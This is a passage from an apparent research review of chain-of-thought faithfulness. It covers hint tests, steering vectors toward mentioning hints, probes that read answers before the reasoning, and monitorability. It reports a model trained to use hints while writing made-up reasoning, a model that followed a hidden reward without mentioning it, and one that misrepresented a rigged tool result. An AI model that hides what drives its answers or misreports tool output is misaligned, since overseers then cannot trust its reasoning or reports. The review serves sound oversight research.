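These results don't contradict the hint test, because reasoning can affect an answer without revealing why the model reasoned that way. For example, the hint might lead a model to focus on Saturn's size, and that reasoning might then lead it to answer A. Zaman and Srivastava separated the part of a hint's effect that passes through the reasoning from the part that bypasses it, and found that some of the effect passed through reasoning that never mentioned the hint. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes a similar explanation, and adds that models may omit a hint simply because mentioning it doesn't help them reach an answer.

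The reasoning about Saturn is faithful if faithfulness only requires the prompt to influence the answer through the written steps, but unfaithful if the reasoning must disclose every critical cause, as Barez and colleagues propose. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports that models often settle on an answer before they start to write. When that happens, the hint has to influence the answer without going through the written steps.

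Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. If n sampled responses follow the hint and c of those mention it, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With n = 10 and c = 2, the score is 0.2 for one response and 1 − 70/210 = 0.67 for four. For the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B came close to 0.9 with 16 responses, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that much of the reasoning was incomplete, on the grounds that extra samples would not help if it were truly unfaithful. But the score rises for any model that mentions the hint occasionally. A model that did so in 13 per cent of its responses to every question would reach about 0.9 with 16 responses,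 and the other 87 per cent would still not disclose the hint.

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used rewards to train a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to use hints without saying so and to make up plausible reasoning instead. The model answered 98 per cent of questions correctly with hints and 38 per cent without them, so it was clearly using the hints, but it never mentioned one.

### Steering models to mention hints

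In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) looked for directions associated with faithful reasoning in models that write out their thinking. Their probes succeeded in middle to late layers, and they concluded that faithfulness is "to some extent" encoded linearly. Steering recovered up to 46 per cent of unfaithful cases, with side effects below 5 per cent. Directions built from artificial reasoning worked about as well as those built from the models' own reasoning.

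To see how widely this kind of steering works, Nguyen and colleagues tested it on Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B. They took questions from GPQA, MMLU (a set of exam questions) and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). The four hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata, a tip about what the automatic grader would accept, and an unethical insider tip. They tried all four hints on GPQA, but on MMLU and BBH they steered the models only when the hint was the professor's opinion.

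They built vectors in four ways.

- The contrastive vector is the difference of means between responses that mention the hint and responses that don't.
- The synthetic vector is the same difference, computed from template responses instead of the model's own.
- The specific optimised vector comes from adjusting a vector until the steered model is likely to write a text that mentions the given hint.
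- The generic optimised vector comes from the same procedure with one fixed text, in which the model resolves to consider the hints in the problem.

They added each vector to one layer at every token the model wrote, then asked another language model whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Mentions increased reliably only in Gemma-3 12B. The table shows that model's results for the professor's hint with the contrastive vector. Hidden hint use is the share of hinted answers whose reasoning doesn't mention the hint.

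| Data set | Began to mention | Stopped mentioning | Change score | Hidden hint use before | Hidden hint use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +0.26 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +0.10 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +0.06 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Across all four hints on GPQA, the change was +0.07. Most of this came from the unethical tip (+0.18), while the tip about the grader gave only +0.01. In the smaller models, mentions across the GPQA hints changed by about one percentage point. Steering slightly increased the share of incoherent responses and had little effect on accuracy, except in Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, where steering worked best but accuracy fell by 7 points.

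### The change score on ten invented answers

The change score compares each response before and after steering:

change = (responses that began to mention the hint − responses that stopped) / all responses

Suppose a researcher steers a model on ten questions, and the model chooses the same option both times.

| Question | Hinted option chosen | Mention before | Mention after |
|---|---|---|---|
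| 1, 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes |
| 5, 6 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | yes | yes |
| 8, 9 | no | no | yes |
| 10 | no | no | no |

Three responses (4, 8 and 9) begin to mention the hint and one (3) stops, so the change is (3 − 1)/10 = +0.2. Hidden hint use doesn't improve, since three of the six hinted answers lack a mention both before steering (4, 5 and 6) and after it (3, 5 and 6).

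According to Nguyen and colleagues, Occhipinti and colleagues instead calculate a recovery rate only over responses that were unfaithful before steering, and report losses separately as side effects. In the invented example, six responses did not mention the hint before steering and three of them did afterwards, so the recovery rate is 50 per cent. If only responses that give the hinted answer can count as unfaithful, three responses qualify and one recovers, so the rate is 33 per cent. The same ten responses can therefore give +0.2, 50 per cent or 33 per cent, depending on the counting method.

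The recovery rate and the net change can also differ widely in real data. On GPQA, 45 per cent of Gemma-3 12B's responses to the professor's hint lacked a mention at first, and steering added one to 22 per cent of all responses. The recovery rate was therefore about 49 per cent, slightly better than Occhipinti and colleagues' best. But 16 per cent of all responses lost their mention, so the net change was only +0.06, which is within the statistical noise. Occhipinti and colleagues' low side effects suggest that their steering was not adding mentions to some responses while removing them from others, but their 46 per cent is a recovery rate and can't be compared with Nguyen and colleagues' net change of +0.26.

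### Why vectors transfer between hints

In Gemma-3 12B, a vector built from one hint increased mentions of a second hint about as much as the second hint's own vector did. The effect depended more on the hint being tested than on the hint used to build the vector. Across all three models, the effect of a transferred vector correlated at 0.87 with the effect of the test hint's own vector, but at only 0.11 with the transferred vector's effect on the hint it was built from. For transfers between data sets, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.22. The higher correlations were partly due to measuring both effects on the same questions. When Nguyen and colleagues used separate halves of the questions, these correlations fell to 0.41 for hints and 0.75 for data sets, though they attribute the rest of the drop to the smaller samples.

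A shared direction would explain this transfer, and some evidence supports one. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for the professor, the metadata and the unethical tip had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, but the grader vector pointed in a different direction. The vector from BBH was nearly at right angles to the one from MMLU, yet it worked on MMLU. The optimised vectors were almost exactly at right angles to the contrastive and synthetic ones, but had similar effects.

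Perhaps several directions lead to the same behaviour, and steering works well in settings where the model is already close to mentioning the hint. The direction may also hardly matter. Tripling the steering strength left the effect on MMLU almost unchanged (+0.28, +0.26 and +0.28), which is odd if the effect depends on how far activations move along a particular direction. If steering only disturbed the model at random, about as many responses should have stopped mentioning the hint as started, but on MMLU ten times as many started. Still, a push in any direction might favour mentions, for example by making the reasoning longer.

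Steering with a random vector of the same length would test this, but Nguyen and colleagues don't list such an experiment. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) made this kind of comparison for the model's answers rather than for whether it mentioned the hint. When steering was strong and in the positive direction, a vector for unfaithful reasoning disturbed a Llama model's answers two to three times as much as a random vector did. Results in the negative direction were mixed.

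### Why probe accuracy did not predict steering

Nguyen and colleagues also trained probes to detect whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and steered at the layer where the probe did best. Across the four GPQA hints, the probe's AUROC had no relation to the size of the steering effect. In Gemma-3 12B, the grader hint had the highest AUROC, 0.66, and the smallest steering effect.

That comparison is weak evidence, because the AUROCs for this model ranged only from 0.61 to 0.66. With fewer than 140 test answers for each hint, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The probes also had more weights than training examples, so they fitted the training data perfectly whether or not they had learned a general pattern. Choosing each layer by its test score inflated the results.

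The results on MMLU are more convincing. Probes averaged 0.89 in Qwen-3.5 9B and 0.84 in Gemma-3 4B, slightly higher than the 0.82 in Gemma-3 12B, but steering had almost no effect in the two smaller models when the hint came from a professor. A probe can succeed by detecting words about the hint that the model has already written, but the activations that reflect those words may not necessarily cause the model to write them, which is what steering requires.

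### Faithfulness, willingness to mention, or attention

The methods Nguyen and colleagues used to build their vectors limit what the vectors can represent. Every method contrasts or promotes texts about hints, and none uses information on whether a hint changed an answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning a hint doesn't establish faithfulness in the usual sense.

Their published rates allow a further check. If steering made reasoning more faithful, mentions should increase mainly where the model followed the hint. The total mention rate and the rate among hinted answers together determine the rate among all other answers. For Gemma-3 12B on MMLU before steering, 62 per cent of all responses mentioned the professor and 32 per cent chose the hinted option. Of those that chose it, 69 per cent mentioned the professor, so the rate m among the others follows from

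0.62 = 0.32 × 0.69 + 0.68 × m

which gives m = 0.59. The same calculation gives the other figures in the last two columns.

| Data set | Hinted answers, before | Hinted answers, after | Other answers, before | Other answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69% | 95% | 59% | 86% |
| GPQA | 61% | 63% | 43% | 60% |

On MMLU, mentions rose by about 26 points whether or not the model had chosen the hinted option. On GPQA, nearly all of the increase came in answers that had not followed the hint, as Nguyen and colleagues also observe. The model seems to have become more willing to mention the hint in general. Not all the extra mentions are unfaithful, since a model can consider the professor's opinion, reject it, and accurately report doing so. But hidden hint use will fall whenever a model mentions hints more often, whether or not it follows them, so the drop from 0.31 to 0.05 doesn't show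 that the model describes its reasoning any better.

Steering might instead draw the model's attention to the hint. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of this idea by checking whether steered models followed the hint more often. Across the GPQA hints, Gemma-3 12B chose the hinted option 71 per cent of the time before steering and 70 per cent after. This counts against greater reliance on the hint, but a model can pay more attention to a hint without accepting it. The generic vector even targets attention, since its text is about considering hints rather than disclosing them, and it worked as well as the others.

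Adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt would help separate these explanations. If the remark were that a Stanford professor likes astronomy, a vector for faithfulness should not make the model mention it, but a vector for attention to such remarks probably would. Singhal and Kumar's model could be used for the opposite test, because its answers are known to depend on hints that it never mentions.

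A direction for faithfulness should also work on unfaithful reasoning that involves no hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* tested this with probes. Probes trained on hints in mathematics questions transferred to other unfaithful reasoning in a Llama model but not in a Qwen model. Those trained on hints in logic questions transferred only in the Qwen model, with scores of just 0.55 and 0.60, where chance is 0.5. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that even if steering improves faithfulness as measured by hints, the improvement may not appear on other measures.

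### Faithfulness and monitorability

More frequent mentions could still help someone monitoring the model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitorability differs from faithfulness. A behaviour is monitorable if a given monitor, reading the reasoning or the answer, detects it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline does.

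One experiment shows that a monitor can succeed while faithfulness remains unknown. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters answered 398 questions with and without a hint from an authority. The monitor, GPT-5.4, then received the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer for 22 cases, and correctly identified all 11 in which the hint had changed the answer. It didn't need the reasoning to do this. Every changed answer was the hinted option and every unchanged answer was correct, so a rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

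In 73 per cent of the selected cases the reasoning mentioned the authority. To find out whether these mentions reflected how the hint worked, Li and colleagues looked for where in the model it took effect. They copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it and measured how much of the hint's effect this undid. The first promising result did not hold up on new data, and none of their seven tests found a site that restored the correct answer more in the changed cases than in the controls. The hint's effect may be spread across the model, or their methods may have been too limited to locate it.

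Their second study shows the opposite combination. The same model analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. Removing a probe's direction for identifying a flaw changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random directions changed 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated step plays a part in the answer. Yet a jury of three language models graded the analyses poorly, even with the reference answers. It chose the right grade 42 per cent of the time, when calling every analysis correct would have scored 53 per cent. In one case, the model claimed that extra null characters in a piece of text would make a program overflow its memory. All three jurors accepted this, although the functions involved stop at the first null character.

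This distinction also affects how useful steering is for oversight. A monitor that can read the prompt already has the hint, so its task is to identify which answers followed it. In Gemma-3 12B's unsteered responses on GPQA, those that gave the hinted answer mentioned the hint about 18 percentage points more often than the others. After steering, the gap was about 3 points, though these figures come from only 139 responses. Checking for a mention would then reveal almost nothing about whether the model had followed the hint, so the monitor would have to examine how the model uses the professor's opinion in its reasoning.

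## Comparing internal answers with written reasoning

People can't reliably label reasoning as faithful, so some researchers train probes to predict the model's final answer, which they can label. They apply the probe to the model's activations before or during its reasoning and compare the predicted answer with what the model has written so far. If the probe already predicts "not prime" with high confidence while the model is writing "let me check whether 3 divides 91", the check may have played no part in the model's answer.

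Comparing a model's internal answer with its written reasoning can show that the model had its answer early, but not where the answer came from. A model asked whether 91 is prime might favour "not prime" from the start because it factored 91 internally or because it found the answer in an answer key. A probe for the answer would give the same reading in both cases.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

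In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activation at the final colon, before the model wrote anything. Their probe was the difference between the average activation before "yes" answers and the average before "no" answers. They shuffled which option letter meant "yes", so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

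The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. The last two columns use 50 correct responses per task, with the reasoning replaced either by three dots or by an edited version that implied the opposite answer.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUROC | Answer changed, dots | Answer changed, edited reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
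| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Judging sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, as one would expect if the model works out those answers while it writes. On anachronisms, the probe's score was near-perfect even though about 12 per cent of the model's answers were wrong. A probe for the correct answer would have misranked those cases, so this probe must have predicted the model's own answer rather than the correct one.

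The model's early answer can still change. On anachronisms, the model hardly needed its reasoning, yet it changed 70 per cent of its answers when the reasoning supported the opposite answer. The 52 per cent for sports is puzzling, because the model was right 77.8 per cent of the time when prompted for only the answer. The dots may have interfered.

When steering along the probe's direction flipped an answer, it often also changed the reasons the model gave. Cox and colleagues had another language model classify the responses in which steering produced a wrong answer. Some were confabulations, where the model invented a premise to support the new answer. For example, one model justified calling a sports sentence plausible by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other responses stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. In one, the model correctly noted that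 limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" to be implausible.

Cox and colleagues argue that the confabulations show the model's reasoning is intact but directed toward a fixed answer, since a damaged model would be unlikely to invent the one premise it needed. This is convincing for the confabulations, but they accounted for only 47 of 200 classified responses in a random sample. Another 40 had true premises and an unsupported conclusion, while 108 had both false premises and an unsupported conclusion. The share of this last kind rose with the steering strength, so general damage probably caused some of the flips.

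The responses with true premises might show that the answer bypassed the written reasoning. However, the researchers steered at every word the model wrote, including the answer, so they may simply have changed the last word. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the answer.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports something similar for multiple-choice questions in three model families. The activations at the end of each option encoded whether that option was correct. Steering the models along the direction for correctness made them write reasoning that supported whichever option the researchers had chosen. Such reasoning was less common in mathematics questions that needed several steps.

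These findings may not extend to models trained to reason at length. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, the probe was much weaker on every task except anachronisms, where its AUROC still exceeded 0.9. Even on that task, steering hardly changed the answers. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models rely more on what they have written, although a different kind of steering might have worked.

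### Deliberation after the answer is readable

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, throughout their chains of thought. They used four-option questions from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways.

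- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- Forced answering cut off the reasoning and made the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it indicated, or "N/A" if it indicated none.

Linear probes on single positions did little better than chance, so the researchers used a probe that pools positions and learns how much weight to give each one. A probe this flexible might compute answers that the model had not. The forced-answering results on MMLU make this less likely, because the model could also give its final answer early when made to choose.

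On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, well before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance in DeepSeek-R1 and improved together. To summarise this contrast, Boppana and colleagues calculate a gap by subtracting the rate at which the probe's accuracy rises from the rate at which the monitor's rises. If the monitor's accuracy rose from 0.25 to 0.95 over the reasoning while the probe's rose from 0.85 to 0.95, the gap would be 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

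| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is much sharper in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS. How hard a question is also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance, and its answer became readable mainly in the second half of its reasoning.

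Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model continues it without disclosing its confidence. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about the phrase "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability above 90 per cent from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

Further reasoning can still correct a mistake after the probe's confidence is high, as another of their examples shows. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence rose to 90 per cent for an answer that was right only for Python 2. The model then identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer, and the probe's reading changed with it.

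Stopping the reasoning early gives an idea of how often this happens. When the researchers ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95 per cent confidence, the model used 68 per cent fewer tokens and kept 97 per cent of its original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80 per cent halved the number of tokens and also kept 97 per cent of the accuracy. Most of the later reasoning was therefore unnecessary for the answer, but some of it corrected mistakes.

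The researchers also asked whether apparent changes of mind were genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0 per cent of the steps in these responses and 4.5 per cent in the others. According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's reading shifts a lot, but the rate in the consistently confident responses was still about half the rate in the others, which doesn't support such strong wording. The timing of these moments also varied between models and datasets. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift in the probe's reading on MMLU, but not on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, changes of mind in the text tended to come before the shift.

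### Which written steps affect the answer

A model can have an early answer and still use some of its reasoning. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, therefore measured the effect of each step separately. They changed numbers in the text slightly and forced the model to answer straight after the step. Let C be the earlier steps and s the step in question, with C′ and s′ their altered versions, and let P be the probability of the answer the model gave after its full reasoning. They computed

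necessity = P(C, s) − P(C, s′)

sufficiency = P(C′, s) − P(C′, s′)

score = ½(|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The second test is there for steps that repeat or check earlier work. In an invented example, a model checks a result it has already derived:

| Earlier steps | P with the check intact | P with the check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

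The check scores about 0.31 because it corrects the answer when the earlier steps are wrong. It would look useless if judged by the necessity test alone.

Most steps scored far lower. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, a Qwen model's steps averaged about 0.03, and only 2.3 per cent scored above 0.7. About 12 per cent of the steps in which the model appeared to check its work scored below 0.005. Zhao and colleagues call low-scoring steps decorative and conclude that harder problems do not make reasoning more faithful. This conclusion seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues.

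The way Zhao and colleagues measured each step's effect may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose the third of fifty steps computes a radius that every later step uses. If the model has to answer right after that step, it will give the right answer a probability near zero whether or not the radius is correct. The step then scores near zero even though the solution depends on it. This would happen most often on hard problems, and it fits the finding that later steps tend to score higher. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may miss some causal pathways. A low score is therefore better evidence that a step had no immediate effect than that the model wrote it for show.

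They computed a "TrueThinking" direction by taking the average activation at the end of steps scoring at least 0.9 and subtracting the average for steps scoring 0. In two tests, they added or subtracted this direction at every token of a step, at one layer. In the engagement test, the model had ignored an altered step and answered correctly, so adding the direction should make it use the step and answer incorrectly. In the disengagement test, an altered step had misled the model, so subtracting the direction should restore the correct answer. The table shows how often answers changed on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, using directions built from a different problem set. Each figure is for the most effective layer.

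| Model | Engagement, random vector | Engagement, TrueThinking | Disengagement, random vector | Disengagement, TrueThinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 2.0% | 49.8% | 30.2% | 69.2% |
| Llama 8B | 5.0% | 14.0% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 21.5% | 59.5% | 44.6% | 56.3% |

The random vectors restored many correct answers, so disturbing an altered step in almost any way can stop a model from following it. The engagement results depend more on the direction used, especially in Qwen. Still, Zhao and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success. A stricter test would require the particular wrong answer that follows from the altered number.

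Their last experiment is harder to explain as damage. They altered the early steps but left a correct self-check in place, then selected cases where the model still answered wrongly. Adding the direction to the check restored the correct answer in up to about 51 per cent of these cases.

Steering with the direction also raised the model's attention to the step by 193 per cent on average. Like the direction that sets a model's reliance on a supplied passage, this direction seems to control whether later computation uses a piece of text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a monitor might compare the direction with a model's activations to find the steps the model uses, but they did not test this and only changed activations in their experiments.

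### Inside a model that hides its hints

In these experiments, nobody knew in advance what had produced the answer, but the answers of Singhal and Kumar's Gemma model clearly depend on hints it never mentions. To see what retraining had changed in the model, they used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's MLP output from its input. The transcoders were trained on the original model, so wherever they failed to reconstruct the retrained model's activations, that model was probably computing something new.

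The new computation was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features that were never active in the original model were active on every prompt tested in the retrained one, so they may be part of a hiding mechanism. Reconstruction errors also followed nearly the same pattern for correct and wrong hints (correlation 0.971). Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of their content.

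Another of their results undermines that conclusion. The hint-specific part of the change was only about a tenth of the total, and the transcoders could not separate hint reading from harmless changes in answer format. If most of the difference comes from format, it will look alike for correct and wrong hints whether or not the model conceals anything. A feature active on every prompt could equally mark the new format. So even in a known case of hidden hint use, the researchers could locate the changes but not identify the concealment.

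### Removing concepts shared by two routes to an answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared what is active when a model answers directly with what is active when it answers after reasoning. They ran five Llama, Gemma and Qwen models both ways and used one SAE to list the features active just before each answer. They then removed the features that appeared on both lists from the direct run and measured

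Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

A large Δp means that the direct answer depends on concepts that are also present after the reasoning, which they interpret as greater faithfulness.

Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer much more than removing the same number of other features, even when the total size of the change was the same. It had nearly as much effect as removing the same number of the most strongly active features. The amount of overlap only weakly predicted the effect: above-median similarity between the two runs raised the chance of an above-median Δp by only 8 per cent in relative terms. The effect usually peaked in the middle to late layers.

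In one case, the models had to draw a conclusion from a passage on Chinese folk art. Some of the influential shared features matched words in the written reasoning, but others did not, including one for translation from Chinese to English. Wang and colleagues conclude that concepts can drive an answer without appearing in the chain of thought. The written reasoning here is only mildly incomplete, since few readers would want a model to report that it had translated a word.

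The larger problem is that Δp does not test the written steps. The researchers read the activations at the answer in both runs and used only questions where the two answers agreed, so one would expect similar features in both. They report checking whether the features simply encode the chosen answer. But a chain of thought full of irrelevant remarks could still end in activations that share the features needed to answer the question. Conversely, reasoning that contributes something new would bring in concepts that the direct answer lacks, and these would not raise Δp. One could test how much Δp depends on the written reasoning by replacing that reasoning with a different argument for the same answer and checking whether Δp falls.

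### Reading and editing an unstated reason

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the tool behind the translated activations in the Claude Mythos Preview assessment. It consists of two language models. The first turns an activation h into a written explanation z, and the second turns z back into an activation R(z). Training minimises the average of

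|h − R(z)|²

so the explanation has to preserve as much of the activation as possible. The finished tools recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. Nothing in this loss requires the explanations to be true or even readable. The researchers start both models on summaries of text, which keeps the explanations in ordinary language.

In a test on Claude Opus 4.6, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Without the code, it always gave an odd number. Explanations of its activations described the reward for even numbers and a suspicion that the request was a test.

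Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed the reason in the explanation at the last character of the code, so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. They converted both versions of the explanation back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at that one character. The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector of the same kind, and it still always replied with a number.

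This is stronger evidence than a readable early answer, because the edit concerned the reason and included no request for an odd number. It suggests that the represented reward influenced the choice. But the example is simple, the model's behaviour was sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and anyone who read the system prompt could have guessed the reason. Repeating the edit with a reward for odd numbers and a request for an even one would rule out that the vector merely promotes odd numbers or obedience.

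In a second case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to compute a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so its reply was true but misrepresented the tool's output. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that result. A separate method, which traces how individual features influence an output, supported this. References to deception appeared only at the misreported number, not before it, which the researchers interpreted as the model registering a discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

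The second method was necessary because the explanations often contain false details. The tool's explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several positions were more often true. These checks cover only claims about the text the model was processing, because there are no known correct answers against which to check claims about what the model believes or intends.

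### Whether a model can notice the mismatch

If a model's activations contain both the cause of an answer and the reasons given for it, the model might be able to report when the two differ. The main evidence on whether models can report their own internal states comes from concept injection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model about its internal state. Models sometimes detected the injected concept and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

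Two simpler explanations could account for some of these successes. Steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to write about bread, so it may name the concept without having detected anything. The disturbance from steering might also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including one about injected thoughts.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports controls for the second explanation. Its 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally answered no when asked whether a concept had been injected earlier in the conversation. When the prompt explained how a model might access its own earlier states, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Answers to unrelated control questions shifted less. The model's responses also carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, compared with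 about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) for perfect identification. Signs of detection were clear in the model's middle layers but weaker in its final layers, which suggests that its activations contained information missing from its denials.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated a year of introspection experiments on a wide range of models and found the results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it. Only developers can directly examine the models that are the strongest candidates for introspection, so Shiller argues that those developers now have to show that their models are different. The results from Claude and from open models could therefore both be accurate without establishing the same ability.

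Detecting an injected concept would be easier than recognising unfaithful reasoning, which requires comparing a cause with an explanation. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer, because it involves comparing an internal state with a written text. Some models could use a record of their earlier intentions to tell their own output from words that a researcher had inserted into their reply. But the copying model would pass this check, because it did intend to write about small primes. To recognise that its reasoning was unfaithful, it would have to detect that its answer of "no" came from the answer key and not from the search it described.
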